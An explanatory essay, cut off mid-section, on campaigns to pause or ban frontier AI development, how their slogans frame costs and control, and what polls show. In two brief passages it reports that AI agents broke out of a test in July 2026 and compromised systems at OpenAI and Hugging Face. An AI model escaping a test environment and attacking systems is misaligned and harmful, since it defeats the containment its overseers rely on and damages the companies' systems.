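# Campaigns to Halt or Restrict AI Development: How They Present the Trade-offs and What They Have Achieved

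## Who wants AI development halted or restricted, and what they ask for

Campaigns to halt or restrict AI development are organized efforts to make companies or governments stop some of the work on advanced artificial intelligence, temporarily or permanently. They became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale dangers from new technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months. The laboratories did not stop. By the autumn of 2026, nurses, climate activists, students and religious leaders had joined with their own demands. Some wanted far more than a six-month pause, and others were more concerned about data centers than about the models.

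Most of the demands concern training. A company makes a large AI model by running enormous amounts of data through it on thousands of specialized chips, and then puts the finished model to work in chatbots and other products. These are separate activities, so a company can stop training its next model and go on selling the last one, and several of the best-known campaigns say explicitly that they would allow this. Their usual target is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the training of their successors. Some aim further ahead, at superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. (Since September 2026 President Trump has used "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, which is a different thing.)

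A pause, also called a "freeze", is a temporary stop to a stated activity. A moratorium is a pause that an authority imposes or the parties agree on, usually until a set date or until some condition is met. A ban has no end date, though its supporters may name conditions for lifting it. Campaigners don't use these terms strictly, and the categories overlap, because a pause "until it is safe" would be permanent if that condition were never met.

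### Pauses, treaties and prohibitions

The most modest demand came from the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Days later, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. Because nobody had a good measure of how powerful a system was, it suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. It hoped the companies would spend the six months agreeing on how to proceed more safely, but each company had an obvious reason to worry that it might be the only one to stop.

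Stop the AI Race, a protest group founded by the activist Michael Trazzi, built its demand around that worry. At a San Francisco march in July 2026, the group called for the head of every major lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). A company gives up very little by making this promise until its rivals make it too. The difficulty is that somebody has to check whether the commitments are credible. Sloan also quoted a post in which the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, came close to accepting the demand. The institute expected that the company would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so, once verification systems existed.

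Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reported that Trazzi's group also used the march to call for an international agreement that would cover Chinese models. Existing systems would remain in use, and researchers would move to narrower applications and safety work. By November the group was asking the United States and China directly to negotiate a treaty against superintelligence, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, which drew on the news agency AFP. One protester, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis, explained that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gets ahead, and if only America slows down, China does.

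PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, has a more detailed treaty proposal. PauseAI (2024) asks for a treaty that all members of the United Nations would sign, and for an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would have to approve training runs above a certain size. Above a higher threshold, it would permit training only with a guarantee of safety. A model crosses that threshold if it has more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), if its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if its developers can expect it to outperform GPT-4. Inspectors would track chips, monitor energy use, visit data centers and encourage whistleblowers. Narrow systems, such as software that diagnoses cancer from images, would be exempt. Companies have long since surpassed GPT-4, so the higher threshold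 would now cover practically any attempt to train a leading model.

PauseAI wants the pause to last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. It accepts that the problem may have no solution, in which case it says nobody should ever train them, so the pause could well turn out to be a ban.

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* also describes a shortcut, in which a halt at any one of three companies would halt the industry. According to the document, Nvidia designs virtually all the chips that companies use for training, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. The claim that one halt would be enough seems too strong for Nvidia, because Google trains models on chips of its own design, but it is more plausible for TSMC and ASML.

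Other groups have settled on some version of an international agreement:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has warned about superintelligence for many years, wants a globally enforced moratorium on developing it, in MIRI's words "as soon as we can, for as long as necessary". Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, drew on the institute's research to propose an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce bans on large training runs and restrict some research. He acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to tell benign work from dangerous work.
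- PauseAI US, a separate organization from PauseAI, brought volunteers from 18 states to lobby Congress for a treaty in April 2026, as De Simone, in *A future worth fighting for*, recounted.
- Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* is a petition by online video creators for a "global slowdown through international agreements", with no threshold or end date attached. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, undertook to deliver it to lawmakers.
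- The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* sets out a treaty with a trigger. States would sign now, and the pause would begin only when government AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable.

That last design at least says who decides when a pause begins. Most of the others leave open who would decide when one ends.

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, another Future of Life Institute project, is narrower than PauseAI's proposal but sets demanding conditions for lifting its prohibition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua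 Bengio, the conservative media figure Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. In ordinary usage the proposal is a ban with conditions for lifting it, though one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The statement specifies no enforcer or threshold. To apply it, a regulator would probably have to choose something measurable to limit, which leads back to rules about training like PauseAI's.

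Two groups take less conditional positions than the statement does. Stop AI, a civil resistance group, wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, thinks that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it, and has proposed holding it back until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### The freeze and the halt to data centers

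Irreplaceable, a new American advocacy organization, called a national walkout for October 20, 2026 to demand an immediate freeze, but it is less clear than in the proposals above exactly what would be frozen. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause* gives the fullest terms: no new AI development until the public has more say in how companies and officials use the technology, a share of its economic benefits, and stronger safety protections. Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reports that one Boston organizer's terms were stronger safety measures and public oversight, with no mention of sharing the gains. Neither version includes a size limit for models or a test for when the public has enough say.

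The slogan and the timetable also differ. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* looks to a new president and Congress in 2029, and to binding federal rules by January 1, 2030. An organization can demand something now and plan to get it later, but someone judging the campaign in 2027 would need to know whether to judge it by the slogan or the timetable.

A data-center moratorium halts the permitting or construction of large computing facilities in a town, county, state or country. Some campaigners want one because of the electricity and water the facilities use, while others see it as a way to restrict AI development. In The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026), a group of longtime social-justice activists argued that the largest models depend on land, permits, grid connections and water, which give the public some control over them. They asked for a moratorium on new facilities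 and computing capacity meant for training the largest frontier models, until enforceable standards exist for safety, environmental protection and transparency. Both aims can appear at the same protest. At the October walkout in Denver, an organizer demanded a freeze on AI and a statewide moratorium on data centers, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*.

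The more AI development these demands would restrict, the harder they are to enforce. A global treaty might stop frontier training everywhere, but it needs signatures from competing governments and an agency that does not exist. An existing county board can often refuse a permit, but that stops only one building in one county, and the company can look elsewhere.

### Why they want it

PauseAI's leaders are mainly worried about extinction and other catastrophes, and they see a pause as a means of preventing them. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes write that they would back a better way to prevent catastrophe if one emerged, and that they organize around a pause because a movement needs one clear demand.

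Many of the people who march with them have other reasons. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a London protest in February 2026 where picture-book illustrators complained that AI was copying and replacing their work, and others talked about water use or the power of large technology firms. PauseAI organized it with Pull the Plug, a British group whose demand is more about democracy than the speed of AI development. It wants citizens' assemblies with legally binding powers over how companies develop AI. At the American walkouts in October, students in Florida were worried about surveillance, and engineering students in Colorado about jobs and the climate. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement (a climate group) and the Women's March among its partners, as well as Stop the AI Race. An even wider mix of groups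 endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. They include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI.

This breadth helps the coalition get noticed, but it probably also makes it easy to divide, because different concessions would satisfy different members. Payment for copied work might satisfy an illustrator, and moving a data center fifty miles away might satisfy its neighbors, but neither would address the risk of extinction. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge a version of this problem when they list, among the strongest objections to their own work, that a mass movement might drift, polarize or turn against AI in general.

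### Who opposes them

The White House is the most powerful opponent of these campaigns. President Trump called warnings of this kind a "hoax" in September 2026, according to Links' *The silent bomb*, an opinion piece hostile to the industry. Technology trade associations generally resist binding limits, and some construction unions oppose data-center moratoriums because their members build the centers. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

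The rest of the industry is harder to classify. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask for a slowdown. The four biggest laboratories then endorsed a slower pace, all within nine hours on September 12, 2026, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

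The Next Web collected critics' objections to the employees' statement. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said that companies that want to stop "could just stop". Others saw established firms protecting themselves from new competitors.

### Four terms for judging the arguments

Catalini's objection is about *displacement*, where a restricted activity moves to another place, firm or country instead of ending. For example, a data center that is denied a permit in Colorado might be built in Wyoming. The Future of Life Institute answered in 2023 that a six-month pause was too short for other countries to catch up. That may have been right, but the argument gets weaker the longer a pause lasts. PauseAI accepts that displacement is a problem and concludes that only an international pause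 would work.

A *trade-off* is a choice in which people can have more of one good only by giving up some of another. For example, a six-month pause trades health for safety if it gives researchers time to test a model for dangerous abilities but delays a medicine that the next model would have helped to find. People who disagree about a pause often disagree about whether a particular trade-off exists. Many signatories of the Superintelligence Statement say that controllable tools could deliver the cures without superintelligence, so a prohibition would sacrifice little. People who expect the largest gains to come from the most capable systems will think the loss is large.

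A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that defines the problem, who caused it and what should be done. For example, campaigners can present the same data center as raising local electricity bills, and so ask for a better deal with the utility, or as a place where a reckless company trains AI it can't control, and so ask for a treaty.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the campaign or the restriction. Links credits public pressure, among other things, with forcing the laboratory chiefs to speak out in September 2026. But in July AI agents had broken out of a test and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The executives might have said the same thing that autumn even if nobody had marched.

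### Four levels of success

People who say that a campaign "worked" can mean different things. They may mean that it won public attention, through news coverage, signatures or a place in political debate. They may mean that it changed official policy, through a law, a regulation, a treaty or a refused permit, or that it led firms to train, build or release less than they otherwise would have. Or they may mean that it changed the resulting harm or benefit, which is presumably what everyone involved ultimately cares about.

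More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute pointed to congressional hearings, emergency White House meetings and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law after the letter, though the timing does not establish that the letter caused them. Firms did not change their conduct in the way the letter asked. The institute's co-founder Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected the letter to stop them.

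A campaign can win attention and persuade policymakers without changing policy. Da Rui and Fournes describe how Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. They are raising money to build that support, so they have an interest in telling this story, but the explanation is believable. A politician who takes on a growing industry faces immediate political consequences, and she gains nothing from it unless voters care.

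A policy can likewise fail to change what companies do. They can train models just below a threshold, move the work abroad or conceal it, and inspectors may not be able to tell. Companies can also change their behavior without any policy, as when a firm halts a project after an accident of its own.

The step from changing what laboratories do to preventing harm is the least certain. If one laboratory stops and its rivals continue, a rival may build the dangerous system at nearly the same time. A laboratory might also stop training for six months, keep buying chips, and then resume with a larger training run than it had planned. Even if everyone stopped and no catastrophe followed, it would be very hard to tell whether the halt had prevented one, and the delay would have real downsides either way.

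## What the slogans and documents say about innovation, prosperity and control

A halt to AI development would have downsides for somebody, even if it saved everyone's life. People who write petitions and slogans for a halt therefore have to decide how to talk about those downsides. Some think there are hardly any, some call them temporary, and others prefer to talk about who would bear them. Their opponents have to decide how to talk about the risks of continuing development.

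### How frame analysis works

Researchers who study this kind of writing often use frame analysis. Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, gave the usual definition of framing in *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (1993). According to Entman, framing something means selecting some parts of it and making them more noticeable in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment, a remedy, or some combination of these.

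Senator Bernie Sanders included all four elements in a September 2026 remark reported by the progressive news site Common Dreams. When you are racing toward a cliff, he said, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal", you hit the brakes. The cliff is the problem, racing is the cause, the driver is obviously reckless, and braking is the remedy. The metaphor leaves out any reason for driving in that direction, so braking appears to have no downside. Someone who thinks AI development will lead to a cure for cancer, with dangers along the way, would give different advice.

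A classic study of how people frame a technology is *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), by the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani. They went through four decades of American television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns, and sorted what they found into a handful of "packages", each with a central idea and its own stock of metaphors and catchphrases. Four of these carry over to AI easily:

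- *Progress*: nuclear power stood for technological development and economic growth. President Trump talks about AI this way. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the United Nations, according to Common Dreams.
- *Devil's bargain*: the electricity was real, but so was the terrible price that people would pay later. PauseAI comes close to this when it writes that AI creates a lot of value, especially for whoever has the most powerful system, and that this is why nobody wants to stop.
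- *Runaway*: people had started something they could no longer control. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter describes an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators can understand.
- *Public accountability*: the trouble was that the companies in charge answered to their owners and not to the public. Irreplaceable wants the people to determine the future of AI, "not big tech CEOs".

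For the first two decades, *progress* was almost the only package used to discuss nuclear power. When a reactor near Detroit partially melted down in 1966, it attracted little attention, and Gamson and Modigliani thought this was partly because journalists had no other way to frame it. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they had several. A package doesn't always imply support or opposition, since a person can see nuclear power as a devil's bargain and still accept it. The *runaway* package was often fatalistic about nuclear power, but the 2023 AI letter combines it with a call for laboratories to stop and for governments to make them if they won't.

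Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, attempted something similar for AI. They ran software over 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. The software places words that people use in similar contexts close together in a space, then picks out clusters. One cluster from Twitter, which the researchers labeled "Existential Risk", included "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". These clusters aren't frames in Entman's sense because a list of words contains no remedy, and the researchers call them building blocks. To find out how people combine the blocks, they conducted 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen people took part in both rounds.

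Anthis and colleagues found three main debates: how developers should build AI, whether an AI system is more like a tool or a coworker, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up. On speed, the interviewees who discussed moral questions tended to talk about either the benefits or the risks, seldom both. Several wanted regulators to step in. Those who favored going faster often regarded the ethics as settled or as someone else's responsibility. When asked directly about trade-offs, some interviewees denied there were any. One said that acting ethically and making money never conflict, because nobody would use a model they didn't trust. Another objected to the interviewer's word "sacrifice" and preferred to talk about priorities. Interviewees who did see trade-offs generally thought other people should make them.

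The researchers recruited interviewees through LinkedIn events, half of the interviewees lived in the United States, and a single researcher coded all the transcripts. Most of the material also predates the campaigns of 2025 and 2026, so it is better evidence of how people in the industry talked than of how protesters do. However, the campaigns show a similar reluctance to name a downside in their own texts.

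### How campaigners describe the loss

Campaigners can most easily reassure people by saying they will keep what they already have. PauseAI's *FAQ* promises that almost all existing AI would stay legal, as would most future models. The Future of Life Institute likewise wrote in its 2023 letter that it did not want a pause on AI development in general. Its more recent *Statement on Superintelligence* opens by saying that innovative AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", and mentions superintelligence only after a "However". Hardin writes that the same tools could fuel a "pro-human AI renaissance".

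These arguments assume that useful tools and superintelligence are separate, so a regulator can stop superintelligence without restricting the tools. That is probably true of software that reads X-rays, but it is much less clear for general-purpose models. A company that trains a better general-purpose model usually sells it as a better tool, and a coding assistant that helps a hospital's programmers can also help develop the next model.

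The restrictions may also widen over time. PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example of the size at which a model would need approval before training, which is smaller than GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. For the longer term, the group wants governments to consider limiting the publication of better training methods and even the improvement of computer hardware, because training keeps getting cheaper and someone might eventually be able to build a superintelligence on consumer machines. The longer a pause on a few giant models lasted, the more it would need other restrictions to support it. Faster chips also improve weather forecasts and video games, so limiting hardware would mean giving up benefits beyond new AI models.

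Some texts say that a pause would only delay the benefits of AI. The Future of Life Institute's letter promises a "long AI summer", in which society enjoys the systems it has and adapts to them. This depends on the pause ending and the wait being tolerable. The best reply is that delayed medicine doesn't help people who die in the meantime, and that the conditions for resuming might never be met. Even some people who want the option of a slowdown share the second concern. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer thezvi quoted an OpenAI employee who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026. The employee promised to fight a permanent pause and a bureaucracy of "endless unachievable gates".

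A delay might achieve more now than it would have a few years ago. thezvi reprinted a comment from someone who used to think slowing down was pointless but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents sped up the best safety researchers he knew. He thought an extra six months might decide how things turn out. That is only one person's impression, but it gives a reason to pause at a particular time, which most of the slogans don't.

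### When the loss is large but worth it

Other campaigners accept that the loss may be large and argue that avoiding extinction is worth it. PauseAI asks readers to imagine a test flight on a new plane whose engineers think there is a 14 percent chance of a crash. The number is the average estimate AI researchers gave in surveys for the chance of a very bad outcome from superintelligent AI. The median was 5 percent, and a minority with much higher estimates pulled up the average. PauseAI gives both numbers and warns that people who work in AI may be biased toward optimism.

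Most people would probably refuse to board at 5 percent too, so the choice of number doesn't matter much. A bigger problem with the comparison is that a passenger avoids all the risk by staying home, while a country that pauses still faces whatever risk remains from rivals, secret projects or its own laboratories when they resume. The decision therefore depends on how far a pause would reduce the danger. Cutting the risk from 14 percent to 13 would still be an enormous benefit when everyone's life is at stake, but the plane comparison alone isn't enough to argue for it.

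In comments that thezvi reproduced, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether its chance of disaster was 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. This seems like a better comparison than the plane, because officials close bridges even though doing so makes commuters' lives worse. It is still imperfect, because officials can close a bridge by themselves and engineers know a great deal about how bridges fail.

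Warnings of extinction can also work against the people who give them. Anthis and colleagues suggest that as the message "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation" spreads, it may lose the call for regulation, leaving a prediction that excites investors. As an example, they cite OpenAI head Sam Altman, who has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of stopping AI development, with a critical role in the decision to start the company. Anthis and colleagues present this mechanism as plausible but did not measure it.

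Within days of the 2023 letter, the AI-ethics researchers Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a statement rejecting it for a different reason. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power. The Future of Life Institute had cited their critique of large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in the letter's first footnote.

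In Entman's terms, the letter's critics disagreed with it about the cause as much as about the problem. Stopping the training of bigger systems makes sense if the danger is that one escapes control. But if the danger is what companies do with the systems they already have, a training pause leaves it in place, and the remedy is to regulate the companies. The promise that existing products can stay on the market is meant to reassure people, but it doesn't reassure those whom the products already harm.

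Their objection assumes that attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms. The letter's questions about propaganda and lost jobs come before its question about the loss of civilization, though its demand concerns only the training of more powerful systems. Anthis and colleagues, citing recent research, think that more concern about one AI risk need not reduce concern about others and may even increase it. If so, the two groups lose less by campaigning together than they feared in 2023, but they would still have to agree on what to ask for.

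### Who pays and who decides

Irreplaceable has more or less merged the two kinds of danger. On its walkout page, the group refuses to sacrifice people's jobs, neighborhoods, privacy or lives so that AI companies can make money. In this view, a few companies gain and everyone else is harmed. An interviewee in the study by Anthis and colleagues made the same complaint about whole countries. British manufacturers once bought cheap Indian cotton, processed it in Britain and sold it back, and the Indian textile industry collapsed within decades. He feared that a few AI companies or countries could do something similar to the rest of the world.

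This frame assumes that the present division of gains will continue and that a freeze would improve it. The second assumption is weaker. Many people also benefit from using chatbots for free or for a small fee. A freeze on new models would leave today's leading firms with the best existing ones and might protect them from competitors. If the problem is that nurses and illustrators don't share in the profits, a tax would address it more directly. A defender of the freeze could answer that workers need leverage to get such a tax, and that they have more of it before companies automate their jobs.

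Other texts object mainly that the wrong people are choosing the loss, and its size hardly matters to them. In its letter, the Future of Life Institute insists that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders". Hardin complains that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent". PauseAI goes further and thinks that even a safe superintelligence would be too powerful for any single company or country to control.

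Altman agrees with at least some of this. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that he told the UN Security Council that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". But campaigners who appeal to the public assume that it would choose restraint and that it has a workable way to choose. The elected US president wants to go faster. Anyone who really believes that the public should decide has to be prepared to lose the vote, which someone who believes AI will end in disaster presumably isn't. Many campaigners seem to hold both beliefs, and the conflict between them isn't apparent as long as they expect to win.

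### The employees' compromise

*Pacing the Frontier* falls somewhere between the campaigners and their opponents. It opens with the dramatically better future that AI could help to create, then turns to the risk that automated research will outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Its signatories want society to have the option to "buy time". They don't say what would be lost by slowing down, perhaps because they are asking only for the tools and not for the slowdown itself. thezvi thought they chose "pacing" over "pause" or "slowdown" deliberately, and that the word allowed people to sign who disagreed about whether it was time to slow down. News coverage still used the word "slow". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, accurately enough described the request as one for tools to slow AI development down if that ever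 becomes necessary.

Soares disliked the letter's wording, especially the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he called a framing device. He argued that it assumes AI is a good thing that needs a little extra care, when the potential to wipe people out is easier to realize than the potential to cure aging. thezvi found this too harsh but agreed with the direction, and would have preferred "potential upside". He thought the letter was about as explicit as it could be without losing signatures. This can't be tested, since there is no blunter letter with its own signatures to compare, but it seems likely that a statement describing the signatories' own work as a probable catastrophe would have attracted fewer of them.

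### What opponents think people would lose

Opponents mostly start from *progress*, and their best-known argument is that a rival would get the benefits. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance in it. This argument has the logic of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the laboratories, though by then Altman, long a proponent of acceleration, was saying that they might "have to pace the rate of AI development".

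The China argument against a pause assumes that China would continue if America stopped, and that whoever builds advanced AI first could control it. If nobody can control it, building it first has little value. PauseAI adds that it wants a treaty China would also sign, and that the Chinese government values control and so has its own reasons to fear uncontrollable machines. Most of the group's evidence about Chinese intentions dates from 2023, however, and a government that wants a treaty may not obey it. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that "the race is not a law of nature" but a product of choices, according to Scripps News. That is true, but in a prisoner's dilemma each country has an incentive to keep racing whatever the other does. The China argument is strong against a pause by one country and much weaker against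 a verified agreement, so a lot depends on whether verification would work.

PauseAI is not entirely consistent about local pauses. Its *Theory of Change* tells supporters not to expect one because of the AI race, but its proposal also calls for individual countries, above all the United States, to pause now.

A second loss is in cures and growth. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", since AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war. This objection is decisive only if the cures depend on more capable general models arriving soon, and those models don't cause a catastrophe that kills more people than they save. The signatories of the superintelligence statement would answer that specialized tools can find the cures. Clinical trials may also be the bottleneck, rather than laboratory research. A new drug still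 has to go through years of trials however quickly a model designed it, though a sufficiently capable model might shorten the trials too. Economists have tried to estimate these gains and the risk, but their results depend heavily on such assumptions.

Opponents of state and local rules often warn that investment will move elsewhere. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, arguing in part that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. The bill was much milder than a pause, but companies can make the same argument against any restriction that applies only in one place. The argument holds only if companies can leave cheaply and the restriction stops applying to them once they do. A company can build a data center in another county, but one that moves its offices out of California will probably still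 want Californian customers, and the state can regulate what it sells to them. Companies also have an incentive to threaten to leave whether or not they would.

The most sweeping claim is that nobody can stop the technology. Three of OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the cost of building it falls every year while the number of people trying rises, so stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. PauseAI replies that advanced AI is not inevitable, because it requires "hordes of engineers with million-dollar paychecks" and an unrestricted supply of extremely complex hardware. This is a good answer as long as training stays expensive. PauseAI's own long-term proposals cover chips and algorithms because they assume it won't.

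Campaigners also point to precedents. The Future of Life Institute's letter says society has paused human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics. PauseAI cites the treaties on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Irreplaceable recalls the million people who demonstrated for a nuclear freeze in Central Park in 1982, and says that Washington and Moscow then stepped back from the brink. These cases show that restraint is possible, but none of the technologies promised as much money as AI does. The timing alone also does not show that the march changed either superpower's policy.

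Some of these claims are hard to reconcile. Opponents of a pause say that nobody can stop AI and also that a pause would prevent cures, but if the first claim is true, a pause can only change who sells the cures. Campaigners have a similar difficulty when they promise that little will be lost and also that the loss is worth bearing. Neither pair is quite a contradiction, because a speaker may want to cover several possibilities, but making both claims makes it harder to tell which one the speaker would give up if the evidence went against it.

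### Casar's ChatGPT and Trump's growth

On September 22, 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he was "not going to stifle growth" of AI, which he said would be bigger than the industrial revolution. The next day Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said, according to Scripps News, but he added that a few billionaires could not be allowed to develop a technology that they admit puts countless lives at risk.

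Casar presents danger to life as the problem, a few billionaires as the cause and the bill as the remedy. He implies a moral judgment with the word "admit", since people who know the danger have less excuse. His opening sentence describes what users might lose as something they already own, "your ChatGPT", and says they can keep it. This leaves out the models that users don't have yet. A pause on advanced development, with federal approval before new releases, would delay the next version and whatever it might have done for them. The current version may not be entirely safe from the bill either. Scripps News reports that the bill would also ban models that try to escape human oversight or deceive people, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment that July. The ban's effect on products already on sale would depend on how the law defined the behavior and how strictly regulators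 applied it.

Trump presents growth as already happening, and the only question as whether regulation will stifle it. He blames the people who want regulation and proposes leaving the technology alone or encouraging it. He dismisses the risk of catastrophe, and in the same speech he compared warnings about AI to climate change, which he has repeatedly called a hoax. He also doesn't say who would get the growth. Someone who wanted to regulate AI could use his example of the industrial revolution too, because it made people vastly richer in the long run but ruined the Indian textile workers mentioned in the interview above.

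Casar responded that experts were warning the technology could kill us all and the president wanted to encourage it. But Trump was using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and Common Dreams, an outlet critical of him, thought he seemed unaware that the word already had a specific meaning. He was probably not promising to build what Casar's bill would ban, so Casar's reply makes the disagreement sound more direct than it was. Casar still had reason to object, because Trump had rejected international regulation of AI.

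The two men's factual claims could both be true, since users could keep ChatGPT while the economy still lost a great deal of growth. To choose between the two positions, a voter would need to know how much of that growth depends on models more capable than today's, how likely those models are to cause a disaster, and how long the pause would last. Neither man estimated any of these.

Frame analysis is good at finding such gaps, but it can't determine whether they matter to an audience. Casar's line might reassure people who use ChatGPT every day, or it might give them the idea that someone could take it away. Anthis and colleagues caution that their method is not suited to strong claims about the causes or effects of how people talk about AI. To learn which effect the line has, researchers would have to show it to some people and not to others, then compare their opinions.

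## What opinion polls show when the cost of a pause is named

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and a majority supports a pause when asked about one. Pollsters seldom mention the downsides of a pause, though, which makes it easier to support. When they do mention slower innovation or competition from China, most people still favor safety rules. But most support for a ban disappears when people can choose safety rules instead.

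### When nobody mentions a price

In September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked American adults about the pace of AI development. Sixty-four percent said it was "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). These answers reflect a general attitude more than support for a particular policy, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a global treaty or just want their bank to bring back human tellers.

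Pew Research Center (2026) has tracked this mood for longer, asking whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. In June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent more excited. The concerned share rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT became popular and the Future of Life Institute published its letter, and it has hardly moved since. By this measure, the campaigns of the last three years don't seem to have made more people worried, although worry might have faded without them. Answers to a different question have changed more. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters whether programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. In July 2025, 48 percent said good and 28 percent said bad. By March 2026, the two answers were tied at 39 percent.

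One of the clearest results on a pause itself comes from the survey company Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025). Between July 30 and August 4, 2025, 1,509 US adults read that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. Of these adults, 67 percent favored the idea, 16 percent opposed it and 17 percent were not sure. Nearly half of the supporters favored it only "somewhat". The question mentioned no experts who opposed a pause.

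In April 2023, after the first pause letter, YouGov tested whether wording affected support for a six-month pause by giving three groups of Americans different versions of the question. Support barely varied, at 58, 61 and 60 percent. But when the research group Rethink Priorities used a more neutral wording that year, 51 percent were in favor and 25 percent against. The samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but some of the support found by one-sided questions is probably weak.

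### When they do

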